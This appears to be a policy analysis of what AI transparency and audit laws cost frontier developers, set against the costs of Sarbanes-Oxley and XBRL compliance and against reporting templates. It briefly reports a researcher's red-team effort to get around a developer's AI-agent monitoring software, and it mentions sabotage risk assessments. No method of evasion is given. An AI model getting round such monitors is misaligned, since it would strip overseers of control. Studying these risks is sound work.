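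METR (2026) had more material for its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, including an unredacted copy of the report. METR reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published a separate document on each. Charnock and colleagues note that in its work with METR on sabotage risk, Anthropic shared "pre-existing internal materials" and answered written and spoken questions. Sharing existing documents takes little work, but staff have to prepare the answers.

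A review can also create work for the next report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One weakness was a staff survey on the use of AI, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Anthropic had also drawn on internal tests of AI research skill and on monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR already had some of this evidence from other projects, which presumably saved both sides some time. But if Anthropic surveyed more people and asked more detailed questions, it would spend more staff time each time it repeated the survey.

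METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about capabilities, how they used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. The models already existed, but staff had to set up the access and gather the information.

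METR assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March and released the public report about nine weeks after it ended. In between, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved the non-public facts it could disclose. The companies then had a week to comment on a draft of the public report, but no right to block it. METR thanked company staff for putting "substantial effort" into a process with no established template, but did not count their hours.

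Some of that effort went into designing the process, and a second round could reuse the design. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements with the companies. A standard contract would reduce this legal work, but Jurkovic and colleagues expect their future reviews to have different terms, following an Anthropic announcement about giving independent evaluators more access.

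An Anthropic employee initiated a separate project in which a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company trying to get around the software that monitors its AI agents. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, and METR included findings from his work in the Frontier Risk Report. This sort of test may be worth far more to a company than a check of its paperwork, but it also costs more, because the company has to give an outsider access to its systems and then fix the weaknesses he finds.

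The assessment of Anthropic's research speed is the only one of these projects with a published staffing figure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. At 40 hours a week, eleven weeks of that work comes to about 1,100 hours, compared with BIS's estimate of 333 hours for a company's reporting over a whole year.

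Those 1,100 hours don't include the time Anthropic spent. If each interview took an hour and the employee needed another hour to prepare, the interviews would add only 30 hours. Finding, explaining and redacting the data could easily have taken longer.

METR also had a harder task than checking whether a quarterly summary is accurate. Its team used the same access to assess a section of the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer who only checked the report's figures against Anthropic's records might not have reached the second conclusion.

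Developers pay no fee for any of this. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization accepts no payment for this work, although companies provide access and tokens. Donors pay METR's staff. An auditor that a developer must hire by law would presumably charge for its time.

### Audits and fees

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Samp and colleagues note that it is the only one of the three state laws on frontier developers to require outside audits. A developer covered by all three will therefore have to report to each state, but only the Illinois law will add the cost of an audit.

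The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have required large developers to hire auditors licensed by the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The auditors would have reported to the director twice a year, and more often if the director asked. They would have checked whether a developer complied with the law and whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Adequacy is harder to judge from documents alone than compliance, so judging it would probably have accounted for much of the cost.

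The audit provisions would have expired after three years, enough time for six regular audits. A company that spent heavily on preparing its records could have spread the expense over only those six, unless Congress renewed the provisions or the company could use the same records for Illinois.

A demanding audit might cost roughly $412,500. That estimate combines the 27.5 weeks of work in METR's assessment, about 138 working days, with the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed for outside evaluators in 2023. Two such audits a year would cost $825,000. An auditor who only checked documents could charge much less, while one who had to test every internal model might charge more.

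New York charges developers a share of DIGIT's running costs. The amount depends on the office's budget and how the state divides the cost, so a developer can't lower it by writing shorter reports or having little to report in a quarter. An estimate of the hours a developer spends on each report would leave this charge out.

### Whether AI could do the work

Much of this work is done on computers, and frontier developers sell AI systems that do that kind of work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that future AI systems will perform many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. If they are right, today's estimates of recurring costs could soon be too high.

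The middle column of the table lists tasks that O'Keefe and Frazier think AI could take over. The last column lists what would be left for people. Most of it is inferred, though O'Keefe and Frazier do mention human red-teaming.

| Part of the work | What AI could take over | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Run benchmarks and some red-team tests | Carry out human red-teaming and judge unclear results |
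| Incidents | Watch for them and draft disclosures | Decide whether an event must be reported |
| Writing | Compile and file transparency reports | Approve the contents |
| Legal changes | Track new rules and turn them into procedures | Settle what an unclear rule requires |
| Regulators' questions | Draft and send replies | Decide what to disclose |

They also expect some costs to remain, because an AI agent cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a required six-month delay before a developer releases a model's weights. They are less optimistic than the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects automation to bring the cost of most compliance close to zero.

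O'Keefe and Frazier cite as evidence compliance staff who report benefits from AI tools and companies that sell such tools, but they treat the companies' claims with caution and do not measure any savings. METR used AI for some of the analysis in its work at Anthropic, where it used most of its free tokens to analyse data. The work still took two and a half people eleven weeks, and nobody has published an estimate of how long it would have taken without AI.

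Human approval could limit how much time AI saves. Suppose a report takes 100 hours, 60 for testing and drafting and 40 for legal checks, redaction and sign-off. If AI cuts the first 60 hours by 90%, the total falls to 46. Even if AI eliminated those 60 hours entirely, the company could get below 40 only by trusting AI with some of the checks.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that the law could encourage developers to use approved compliance tools. A developer that used one properly might face fewer inspections, or a court might presume that it had complied unless someone proved otherwise. Staff would then spend less time checking the tool's output, but they would still have to check what went into it, because the developer would lose this protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information.

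Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a bill to restrict the export of model weights that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The bill would apply one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify the models covered by the bill. The tool would have to produce no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and be available to every company on fair terms.

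It could be hard to prove that a tool meets that standard. To be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an official would need to see it identify roughly 300 of them without a miss. There may not be 300 independent models of that kind to test. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that triggers would be hard to design and that a dangerous capability could arrive before the tool that detects it, in which case the rule would take effect too late.

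California's law is already in force, and New York's has a fixed start date, so a trigger would not delay the reporting duties under either. Developers could still use AI to meet those duties, but running safety evaluations is one of Charnock and colleagues' privileged tasks. A developer that used a model for this would have to list the model in the inventory, report on its use, and explain why it could trust the results.

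Automation could also make full reports necessary more often. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and its staff thought AI was responsible for much of the acceleration. The hypothetical company that spent 40 hours on a routine report and another 300 after a big jump in capability averaged 140 hours a quarter with one jump every three quarters. If the jumps came twice as often, it would average 240 hours, and AI would have to cut the hours for each report by about 42% to bring the average back to 140.

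## What happened to costs under older disclosure rules

Frontier developers have not published the cost of their reports, but companies covered by two older US disclosure rules have answered surveys about theirs. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes listed companies report on whether their accounting controls work. The other rule makes them file their accounts in XBRL, a format that software can read. Costs under both rules tended to fall after the first filings, as Charnock and colleagues would expect. But section 404 costs fell much less than California's economists assumed costs would fall under the state's privacy rules, and large companies still spend more than $1 million a year on section 404.

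### The forecast for section 404

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess every year whether the company's internal controls are effective. Internal controls are procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that two people approve each large payment. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on the controls too. To comply, staff had to work out where the accounts could go wrong, list the controls that covered those risks, then document and test them. Listing the controls was similar to compiling a model inventory, because staff had to find out what the company already did before anyone could report on it.

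The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, estimated in advance that 13,632 companies would spend an average of 278 staff hours a year preparing, reviewing and filing the report (SEC, 2003). It estimated the full cost at $91,000 per company.

Critics have since cited that figure as proof that the SEC had no idea what it was imposing. Lee argues in *About That $91,000* that these critics compare it with the wrong costs. The SEC made the estimate for the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law under which BIS later produced its 5,000-hour estimate. The $91,000 covered only the labour of reporting under section 404(a). It left out auditors' fees, software and travel, as well as the cost of maintaining the controls themselves, because a 1977 law already required companies to have them.

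A survey by the SEC's own economists (SEC 2009) allows a fairer comparison. Finance executives at 2,907 of the 8,215 companies on the SEC's list responded in December 2008 and January 2009. Companies that complied only with section 404(a) reported a median of 500 staff hours for a recent year and an average of 1,694. The average is about six times the forecast, even though these companies were mostly small. Some of the hours may have gone into maintaining controls, which the forecast excluded. If BIS underestimated frontier reporting by the same factor, the actual average would be about 2,000 hours per company instead of the 333 it estimated.

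Companies' own forecasts were too low as well. Financial Executives International, an association of finance executives, surveyed its members three times around the first deadline. The average estimate rose from $1.93 million in January 2004 to $3.14 million that July, according to the association's research foundation, FERF. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* reported that the actual first-year cost averaged $4.36 million at 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion. Much of the overrun came from consultants, software and auditors. Finance executives know their own companies well and still underestimated the cost, so a frontier developer's estimate of its setup cost may also turn out too low.

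### How far costs fell

FEI's members reported average compliance costs of $3.8 million for the second year, 16.3% less than for the first. PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* reports that spending on consultants and software fell by 22.7%, auditors' fees for the attestation by 13% and staff time by 11.8%. In the third year the average cost fell another 23%, to $2.9 million, although FEI found auditors' fees virtually unchanged. The average for the fourth year was $1.7 million.

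The second-year figure is the most reliable of these. Different members answered each survey, and FEI's staff doubted whether they could compare the results, so they asked companies for the percentage change in their own costs. For the fourth year, FEI (2008) warned against a direct comparison with the year before.

Taken at face value, the four averages add up to about $12.8 million, with 34% of it in the first year. If the fourth year's $1.7 million is the recurring cost, the spending above that level in the earlier years, about $6 million in total, could count as setup. More than half of that $6 million came in the second and third years, so companies evidently did not finish their section 404 setup before their first report.

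The SEC's survey covers many more companies and groups them by their experience with section 404(b) and by public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float of $50 million to $150 million spent an average of 0.79% of their assets on section 404 in their first year and 0.59% from the fourth year on. For companies between $150 million and $700 million, the cost fell from 0.61% to 0.27%, and for larger companies it fell from 0.14% to 0.08%. The SEC concluded that companies had absorbed the start-up costs by the third year.

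If the later figure is the recurring cost, setup made up about 25% of the first-year cost of section 404 at the smallest companies, 56% at the middle group and 43% at the largest. Total recurring costs would then have passed setup costs within one year at the smallest and largest companies, and within two years at the middle group. California's economists put setup at 70% to 85% of the first year's work on a privacy risk assessment.

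This comparison has two weaknesses. The SEC compared companies at different stages instead of following the same companies over time. And the most experienced companies reported costs from after 2007, when the SEC had eased its guidance, so experience alone probably lowered costs by less than the figures suggest.

The smallest companies' costs hardly fell in dollars. After the 2007 changes, those in their first year spent an average of $760,000, and those in their third year or later spent $785,000. But the median fell from $563,000 to $505,000, so a few companies with very high costs may have kept the average up.

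### Why costs fell

Some of the early spending went on repairs. A company might find in its first assessments that a control had never worked, fix it, and count the expense as a cost of section 404. The share of companies reporting a material weakness (a flaw serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts) fell from 16.9% in the first year to 10.5% in the second, and as of April 2007 stood at 5.4% for the third, according to the *Statement on the Adoption of a Revised Auditing Standard* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors.

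A frontier developer could face similar repair costs if it found an untested model in use during its first inventory, and whether the reporting law caused those costs would be debatable. The SEC's economists faced the same question about controls that the 1977 law already required. They pointed out that a company might never have fixed those controls without section 404.

Some of the first-year cost was waste. Grundfest (2006), in *Fixing 404*, described broad agreement that companies and auditors had carried out the first round inefficiently, although people still disputed how much costs fell in the second. When costs fall because auditors stop doing unnecessary tests, the money spent on those tests was not a setup cost, and a regulator could have prevented the expense with clearer instructions.

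The SEC and PCAOB tried to provide those instructions in 2007. The SEC told managers to concentrate on the controls that mattered most to the accuracy of the accounts. The PCAOB's new standard let auditors use more judgement, drop unnecessary procedures and rely more on others' work. Among companies subject to section 404(b), the average total cost fell by 19%, from $2.87 million the year before the changes to $2.33 million the year after.

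Companies were also gaining experience, so it is hard to say how much of that fall came from the new guidance. First-time filers provide a partial test, since they had no experience in either period. Those with a float of $50 million to $150 million spent an average of $755,000 before the changes and $760,000 after. Their auditors' fees for the controls fell from $228,000 to $161,000, but their own staff costs rose from $298,000 to $356,000. The totals come from small samples of 50 and 62 companies, and the rise in staff costs was not statistically significant. Still, looser guidance doesn't seem to have made the first year much cheaper for these companies.

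The changes may have reduced costs more for companies in their second year. Companies of the same size in their second year spent an average of $1.08 million before the changes and $537,000 after them. But companies with three or more years' experience showed no such saving, so the result could be partly due to chance, since few companies answered.

### XBRL filings

XBRL reporting is much simpler. Companies match each figure in their financial statements to a standard label, so that software can find, say, net income in every company's accounts. A company that reports much the same items next quarter can probably reuse most of its labels.

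The time companies spent preparing XBRL filings fell sharply after the first one, according to *XBRL adoption increasing, eases over time*, a brief report on a survey by accountants and the XBRL industry. For that first filing, 57% of companies needed more than 120 hours.

Prices also fell over the longer term. XBRL US (2014), working with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), surveyed 14 firms that prepared the filings for 1,299 small companies. About 69% of the companies paid $10,000 a year or less. The AICPA (2018) and XBRL US repeated the survey for 2017, with 13 firms and 1,032 companies, and found that the average price had fallen by 45%, from $10,000 to $5,476. Accounting Today's *AICPA sees 45% drop in XBRL costs for small reporting companies* reports that the share paying $5,500 or less rose from 29.9% to 68.6%.

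Better software and competition between filing firms may explain much of this. The SEC expected as much when it introduced a later version of the format, and gave small companies until the third year to adopt it so that they could learn from earlier filers and benefit from any fall in prices. Frontier developers have less to gain from a market for filing services, because there are few of them and each would be reluctant to show its internal models to an outside firm.

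The surveys recorded what companies paid outside firms, but not the cost of having their own staff answer questions and check the results. They also began after companies had been filing for some time, so they show that prices kept falling but not how the cost of setup compared with the cost of repeat filings. Large companies paid outside firms more, an average of $21,000 in a 2013 survey described in CFA Institute's *The Cost of Structured Data* (2017), but this was still a tiny fraction of the cost of section 404.

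XBRL is cheap largely because it deals with figures that accountants have already produced, whereas section 404 requires a company to test whether its controls work. A frontier developer's quarterly summary involves both. Copying last quarter's list of models into a fixed form should become cheap quickly, as labelling accounts did, but confirming that those models' safeguards still work is closer to section 404 testing.

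### Where costs did not fall

Some companies are exempt from section 404(b) while they are small or new to the stock market. When they lose the exemption, their auditors have to do more work, so the change in audit fees is a recent measure of the cost of starting to comply. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 such companies between 2019 and 2023. The median audit fee rose by $80,000 in the year before the change, by $219,000 (13%) in the year of the change and by another $47,000 in the year after. GAO described fees as levelling off, but they did so at the higher level. If the increase in the first year had mainly paid for setup, fees should have fallen in the second.

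The table compares these results with those of the other surveys. For XBRL, the earlier figure is from several years after the rule began.

| Cost measured | Sample | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404, average total (FEI) | 217 companies, later 168 | $4.36 million in year one | $1.7 million in year four | Down 61%, with different companies |
| Section 404 as a share of assets, float of $50–150 million (SEC) | 97 company-years, then 83 | 0.79% in year one | 0.59% from year four | Down 25% |
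| The same, float of $150–700 million | 101, then 254 | 0.61% | 0.27% | Down 56% |
| The same, float above $700 million | 92, then 416 | 0.14% | 0.08% | Down 43% |
| Median rise in audit fees after losing the exemption (GAO) | 98 companies | $219,000 in year one | A further $47,000 in year two | No fall |
| XBRL, average price for small companies (AICPA) | 1,299 companies, then 1,032 | $10,000 in 2014 | $5,476 in 2017 | Down 45% |

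Costs under section 404 have also stayed fairly flat over the long run. The consulting firm Protiviti surveys companies about these costs every year, and its *Sarbanes-Oxley Compliance Survey* (2011) reported that they tend to stabilise and even fall after the first years. Protiviti's representatives told GAO that companies' internal costs stayed about level from 2016 to 2023, helped by outsourcing and cheaper labour abroad. In the 2023 survey, companies with more than $10 billion in revenue averaged about $1.8 million in internal costs alone.

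Auditors and finance executives told GAO that section 404(b) costs had risen in recent years. A member of one company's audit committee reported that its auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB for demanding more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. This is one company's account, but it suggests how recurring costs could grow without a new law. Developers' costs could rise in the same way if California or New York officials start asking for more evidence behind each quarterly summary.

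Companies have bought AI and cloud software to automate their controls, and Protiviti expects the automation to save money eventually. But finance executives told GAO that auditors have to test each new system in its first year, which makes that year's audit more expensive.

### Why frontier developers may save less

A control over invoices may work the same way for years, so a company can reuse its description of the control and much of its testing plan. But an AI developer may replace the model behind an internal tool several times a year. It would then resemble a company that keeps installing new accounting systems and pays the extra first-year testing cost each time. If a company in the SEC's middle group had to repeat half its setup every year, its annual cost after the first year would be 0.44% of assets instead of 0.27%, or 72% of the first year's cost instead of 44%.

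Audit fees also complicate the comparison. Auditors check the accounts and the controls together and usually send one bill, so the SEC had to ask executives to estimate the share that belonged to section 404(b). They put it at 38% of the fee before the 2007 changes and 35% afterwards. California and New York do not require an audit of internal-use summaries, so companies that complied only with section 404(a) are a closer match. Their costs show no clear trend: the average fell from $425,000 to $336,000, while the median rose from $111,000 to $162,000. Many of these companies were still new to the work, because the SEC had repeatedly postponed the deadline for small companies.

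Most of the sources for these figures also had a stake in the results. Finance executives wanted lighter rules, so they had reason to report high costs. Protiviti sells help with compliance, and XBRL US promotes the format whose price it measured, so both had reason to report falling costs.

The SEC's survey of section 404 costs is probably the least biased. About 35% of companies responded, compared with around 5% in most other surveys on the subject. The SEC also telephoned a random sample of 500 companies to encourage them to reply, and those that did gave much the same answers as companies that responded without a call. When the SEC checked the reported audit fees against public filings, it found them slightly low on average, mainly because the survey used a narrower definition. It could not check staff hours, the largest part of the cost, in a comparable way.

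### Small companies and AI startups

In *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that disclosure rules hurt startups most. He reasons that penalties for mistakes make accurate disclosure expensive and that a large company can spread this expense over a big legal team. A startup may have no general counsel, so its founders and engineers would do the work instead of building the product. Perault also worries that startups would have to satisfy different rules in many states. He gives no cost figures, and his employer would benefit from lighter rules, but evidence from section 404 supports his basic point.

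In their first year of complying with section 404, the smallest companies in the SEC's comparison spent 5.6 times as large a share of their assets on it as the largest did. From the fourth year on, this relative burden was higher, at about seven times, because costs fell proportionally more at the largest companies. The gap in percentage points did narrow as setup costs disappeared, and the SEC took this as a sign that the extra burden on small companies eases.

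Small companies paid more for audits relative to their revenue even before they had to comply with section 404. Those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, which took the figures from a GAO report. The SEC's economists also found that ordinary audit fees were about as disproportionate for small companies as the costs of section 404 were once companies had enough experience with it. Any rule with fixed costs adds to small companies' disadvantage.

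Disclosure rules may even change who owns a company. Insurance Journal (2006) describes a RAND Corporation study which found that the tendency of private firms to buy small listed companies rose by 53% in the year after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, relative to similar foreign companies. The effect appeared only at companies worth less than about $20 million and disappeared after five quarters. No company had to file a section 404 report that early, so owners were probably reacting to costs they expected or to other parts of the Act.

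Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told a House subcommittee that financial regulation has important indirect costs, which may arise at companies of any size. A survey of staff hours and fees would miss many of these costs.

The frontier laws address Perault's objection mainly through their thresholds. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a startup that adapts someone else's model will rarely count as a frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers must still produce transparency and incident reports. Some of the transparency report's contents, such as the release date and supported languages, also appear on the short fact sheet that Perault proposes.

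The cost would be modest even for a developer just above the threshold. If it spent $2.33 million a year, the average for audited companies under section 404 after the 2007 changes, that would be a little under 0.5% of $500 million in revenue. The same expense would be less than 0.005% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion. The smallest developers that owe summaries would therefore still spend a larger share of revenue than the largest, but none of these developers is a startup of the kind Perault describes.

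Costs can also rise suddenly when a company crosses a threshold. GAO found that some companies pay auditors to examine their controls before the exemption ends, which may explain why fees had already risen by $80,000 in the year before it ended. A fast-growing AI developer may have less warning. California's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in December could owe its first quarterly summary by the end of March. Unless it had started its inventory while still exempt, it would have about three months to complete the inventory and write the summary.

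## Standard templates and the risk of rigid rules

Neither California nor New York has settled what a developer's summary should contain, which makes the job harder for a company with three months to write its first one. A standard template could settle this for all developers, but it could also include fields that don't fit their models and encourage stock phrases. The best evidence on both effects comes from a voluntary form that 24 organisations had completed by late November 2025.

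### How a template saves work

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 countries launched in 2023 to promote safe and transparent AI, has a reporting form for organisations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the form and publishes the answers. The form has 39 questions about how an organisation manages risk, but it doesn't specify whether the answers should cover one model or the whole organisation. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, found that 13 of the 24 reports described company-wide practices, 10 also included details of particular models, and one was mostly about models.

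People told Bogen and colleagues that this freedom could put companies off, because they had to spend time deciding what to include and how to measure and present it. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes the same uncertainty about scope in interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants. The interviewers also proposed a shared glossary, since companies used words such as "safety" and "robustness" in different ways.

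A frontier developer would similarly have to decide which internal models to cover, since the competing definitions produce different lists. If a template had a single definition, the developer's lawyers and engineers wouldn't have to argue over which one to use, but they would still have to investigate each model.

Many of the companies interviewed found that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and clarify who did what. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also lists better coordination among the benefits participants reported. Most of this looks like setup work, since a company that has agreed on its terms should not need to do so again the next year. But neither the interviews nor the review by Bogen and colleagues gives completion times, so they can't show how many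 hours a clearer form would save.

Standard fields also make answers easier to reuse. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which is meant to help signatories compile basic facts about a model. The form has tick boxes for the kinds of input a model accepts and recommended lengths for written descriptions, from 20 words on its architecture to 400 on its training. Together these descriptions come to about 3,000 words. For the next model, a developer would need to change only the answers that differ.

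The form also builds in some of the redaction. A developer gives the European AI Office the number of parameters in its model to two significant figures, but gives national authorities and business customers only a range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion. A form for internal use could work the same way. The regulator might receive the exact number of staff with access to a model while the public saw a range, so nobody would have to decide every quarter how much to reveal.

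### One report for three regulators

Delaney and colleagues' guide to a single report for California, New York and the EU has 27 categories of evidence, 15 on models that misbehave and 12 on insiders. It fixes the headings and sets standards for the reasoning, but leaves the length and most of the measurements to the developer.

Suppose a company that has signed the EU Code has an unreleased model, Model A, that proposes changes to its training code, and the Code applies to this model. The table shows how four parts of one report would serve each regime, using the clauses Delaney and colleagues cite.

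| Part of the report | Entry for Model A | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Proposes changes to training code for 600 staff | Not listed for the summary, but needed to explain the risk | Measure 7.1 requires past and expected uses |
| Risk | Very unlikely to sabotage the code unnoticed | Required, as a summary of any assessment | Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risk |
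| Safeguards | An engineer approves each change and software monitors the model | Not listed for the summary; the public framework covers them | Measure 7.3 requires all security mitigations |
| Insider threats | Who can copy the weights, and how the company would notice | Not listed for the summary; can go in a confidential annex | Part of the security mitigations |

The company can use the same text for all three regulators in every row. California then adds little except its own filing, and New York also requires DIGIT to approve any schedule other than the default. The EU adds the most, since its report must also cover use outside the company and justify the risk in more detail. If staff also use a Model B, one American summary can cover both models, but each needs its own European report. Incident reports stay separate in all three jurisdictions.

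As a hypothetical example of how much the common report might save, suppose the company needs 30 hours to gather and check the shared facts, 2 hours to prepare each of two state filings, and 12 hours to turn the same facts into a European report. Preparing the three reports separately would take 106 hours, compared with 46 if the company gathered and checked the facts once.

That comparison overstates how much time the common report saves, because a sensible company would already send both states the same text. Its reports would then take 76 hours, and the common report would save 30 of those, but only when a European report is due. With one European report a year, the company's annual total would fall by 17%, from 178 hours to 148. With one every quarter, it would fall by 39%.

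### Accepting another regulator's report

Regulators could also keep their own forms but accept reports written for another authority. California's law already allows this for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow those federal requirements, and does follow them, then counts as complying with California's. The provision does not cover summaries of internal-use risk.

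California and New York could recognise each other's summaries fairly easily, but in the example above this would save only two hours a quarter. Recognising the European report would be harder. It covers one model, and much of it is about public use, so a California official who accepted it would still need information about the company's other models. A short cover note could provide that, but the company would then be writing something specifically for California again.

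The states would also need to protect confidential information in the European report under their own law. Article 78 of the AI Act, for example, makes information from the *Model Documentation Form* confidential when the AI Office or a national authority holds it. Equivalence also may not last, because if DIGIT added new questions, someone would have to decide whether the other regulator's report still covered them.

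The Hiroshima form shows the limits of a common form that has no legal recognition. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft in 2024. Their feedback included suggestions to align it with other voluntary reporting schemes and concerns about the confidentiality of sensitive answers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) set out a plan to compare the form with existing ones and remove duplication where possible. But the OECD warns participants that completing the form "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks", so a company can reuse its answers but still has to file separately under those frameworks.

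### Irrelevant boxes and stock phrases

A form can also create work when some of its questions don't apply. TELUS Digital marked several sections of the Hiroshima form as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Each of these answers takes little time, but someone has to check that the question doesn't apply. Similarly, a developer using the *Model Documentation Form* for an unreleased model would be unable to fill in the release date, the date the model reached the EU market, the distribution channels or perhaps the licence. Yet the form has no field for how the company's own staff use the model, which is the main thing an internal-use report has to explain.

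When the OECD proposed a form for multinationals to report to tax authorities country by country, companies objected to the extra time and cost and argued that the draft simplified matters only for the authorities, according to International Tax Review's *OECD announces changes to CBCR guidelines*. They had a reason to object, since they would have had to fill in the form, but the OECD did change its draft in response. A frontier developer could have the same problem if a regulator wanted internal computing reported in hours of chip time and the company recorded it in tokens.

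The Hiroshima reports also contain a lot of vague text. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and Bogen and colleagues found that companies often confirmed that they had a policy without describing it. Most companies did not clearly separate practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They described safety tests but seldom gave error rates or scores.

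The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, or from less than a quarter of a page to about one and a half pages per question. A third of them relied heavily on links to other documents. Some companies used the links to add detail, and others used them in place of an answer. Replacing answers with links may save a company work, but it makes reports hard to compare over time because a linked page can change or disappear.

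Some of the vaguest answers came from companies that train general-purpose models. Bogen and colleagues concluded that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they have the staff to give more. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the review, but their donations are unlikely to explain a finding that reflects poorly on large developers.

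These reports are imperfect evidence of what developers would tell a regulator in confidence. They are public and voluntary, and most participants don't train frontier models. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether the answers are accurate. California and New York can impose penalties, which should make companies more careful, but their answers could just as easily become vaguer if lawyers think a general statement is safer than a precise one.

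Reusing text adds to the problem in later reports. Sentences such as "our safeguards remain effective" are the easiest to copy and most need checking. The *Model Documentation Form* has a version number and one update date for the whole document, so a reader can't tell which answers the company has checked recently. A date beside each reused statement would take little space and make an unchecked answer easier to spot.

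Finally, a developer may treat the form as the limit of what it should report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any proposed standard and try to prevent it by stressing that their list is incomplete. That may not persuade a legal team that worries every extra sentence could turn out to be misleading.

They also recognise that developers might look less closely at their own practices if they had to publish unfavourable findings. A form that recorded only the number of weaknesses found would make the company that searched hardest look the worst, so it would also need to record how much testing each company had done.

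### The case for flexible rules

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) made the best-known case for flexible rules. It argued that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months, and it called for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that could change as developers and governments agreed on better practices. Anthropic has an interest in keeping such rules light because it would have to comply with them, but its point about evaluations is sound, because the best models may be close to the maximum scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

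The argument is much weaker for facts that don't depend on a test. A regulator can ask how many people have access to a model, or what the model is allowed to change, without knowing which benchmark will matter next year. Even Anthropic wanted some firm requirements. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* lists seven minimum standards for a developer's safety framework, including a named officer responsible for it and a five-year record of earlier versions. The proposal would also require a system card for each new model and prohibit false statements about compliance.

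The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made a similar distinction. It contained no key performance indicators, which are fixed measures of whether a company has met a commitment, and told readers not to expect them in the final version. It strengthened the reporting commitments instead. But it kept a detailed form for stable facts such as a model's size and the computation used to train it. The table compares what each design standardizes.

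| Design | What it fixes | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Documentation Form* | Fields, units, recipients and recommended lengths | Short descriptions |
| EU Code's model report | Topics, including uses, safeguards and reasons for accepting risk | Much of the evidence and wording |
| Hiroshima form, first version | 39 questions | Scope, length and level of detail |
| Delaney and colleagues' guide | Two threats, three risk factors and standards of argument | Which evidence to include, with reasons for omissions |
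| Anthropic's proposal | Minimum contents of a safety framework, and a system card | Test methods and most of the detail |

A template for a safety case would belong near the guide in this table. It could fix the claim and the types of argument while letting each developer choose its evidence. A company that has never written a safety case would then not have to invent the structure. The template would save much less on the tests, which depend on the model and how staff use it.

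### The case for firmer forms

Regulators could compare reports more easily if companies answered the same questions in the same units. Delaney and colleagues would like industry groups or regulators to produce standard templates for internal-use reports. They point to STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which researchers have already used to compare developers' model reports.

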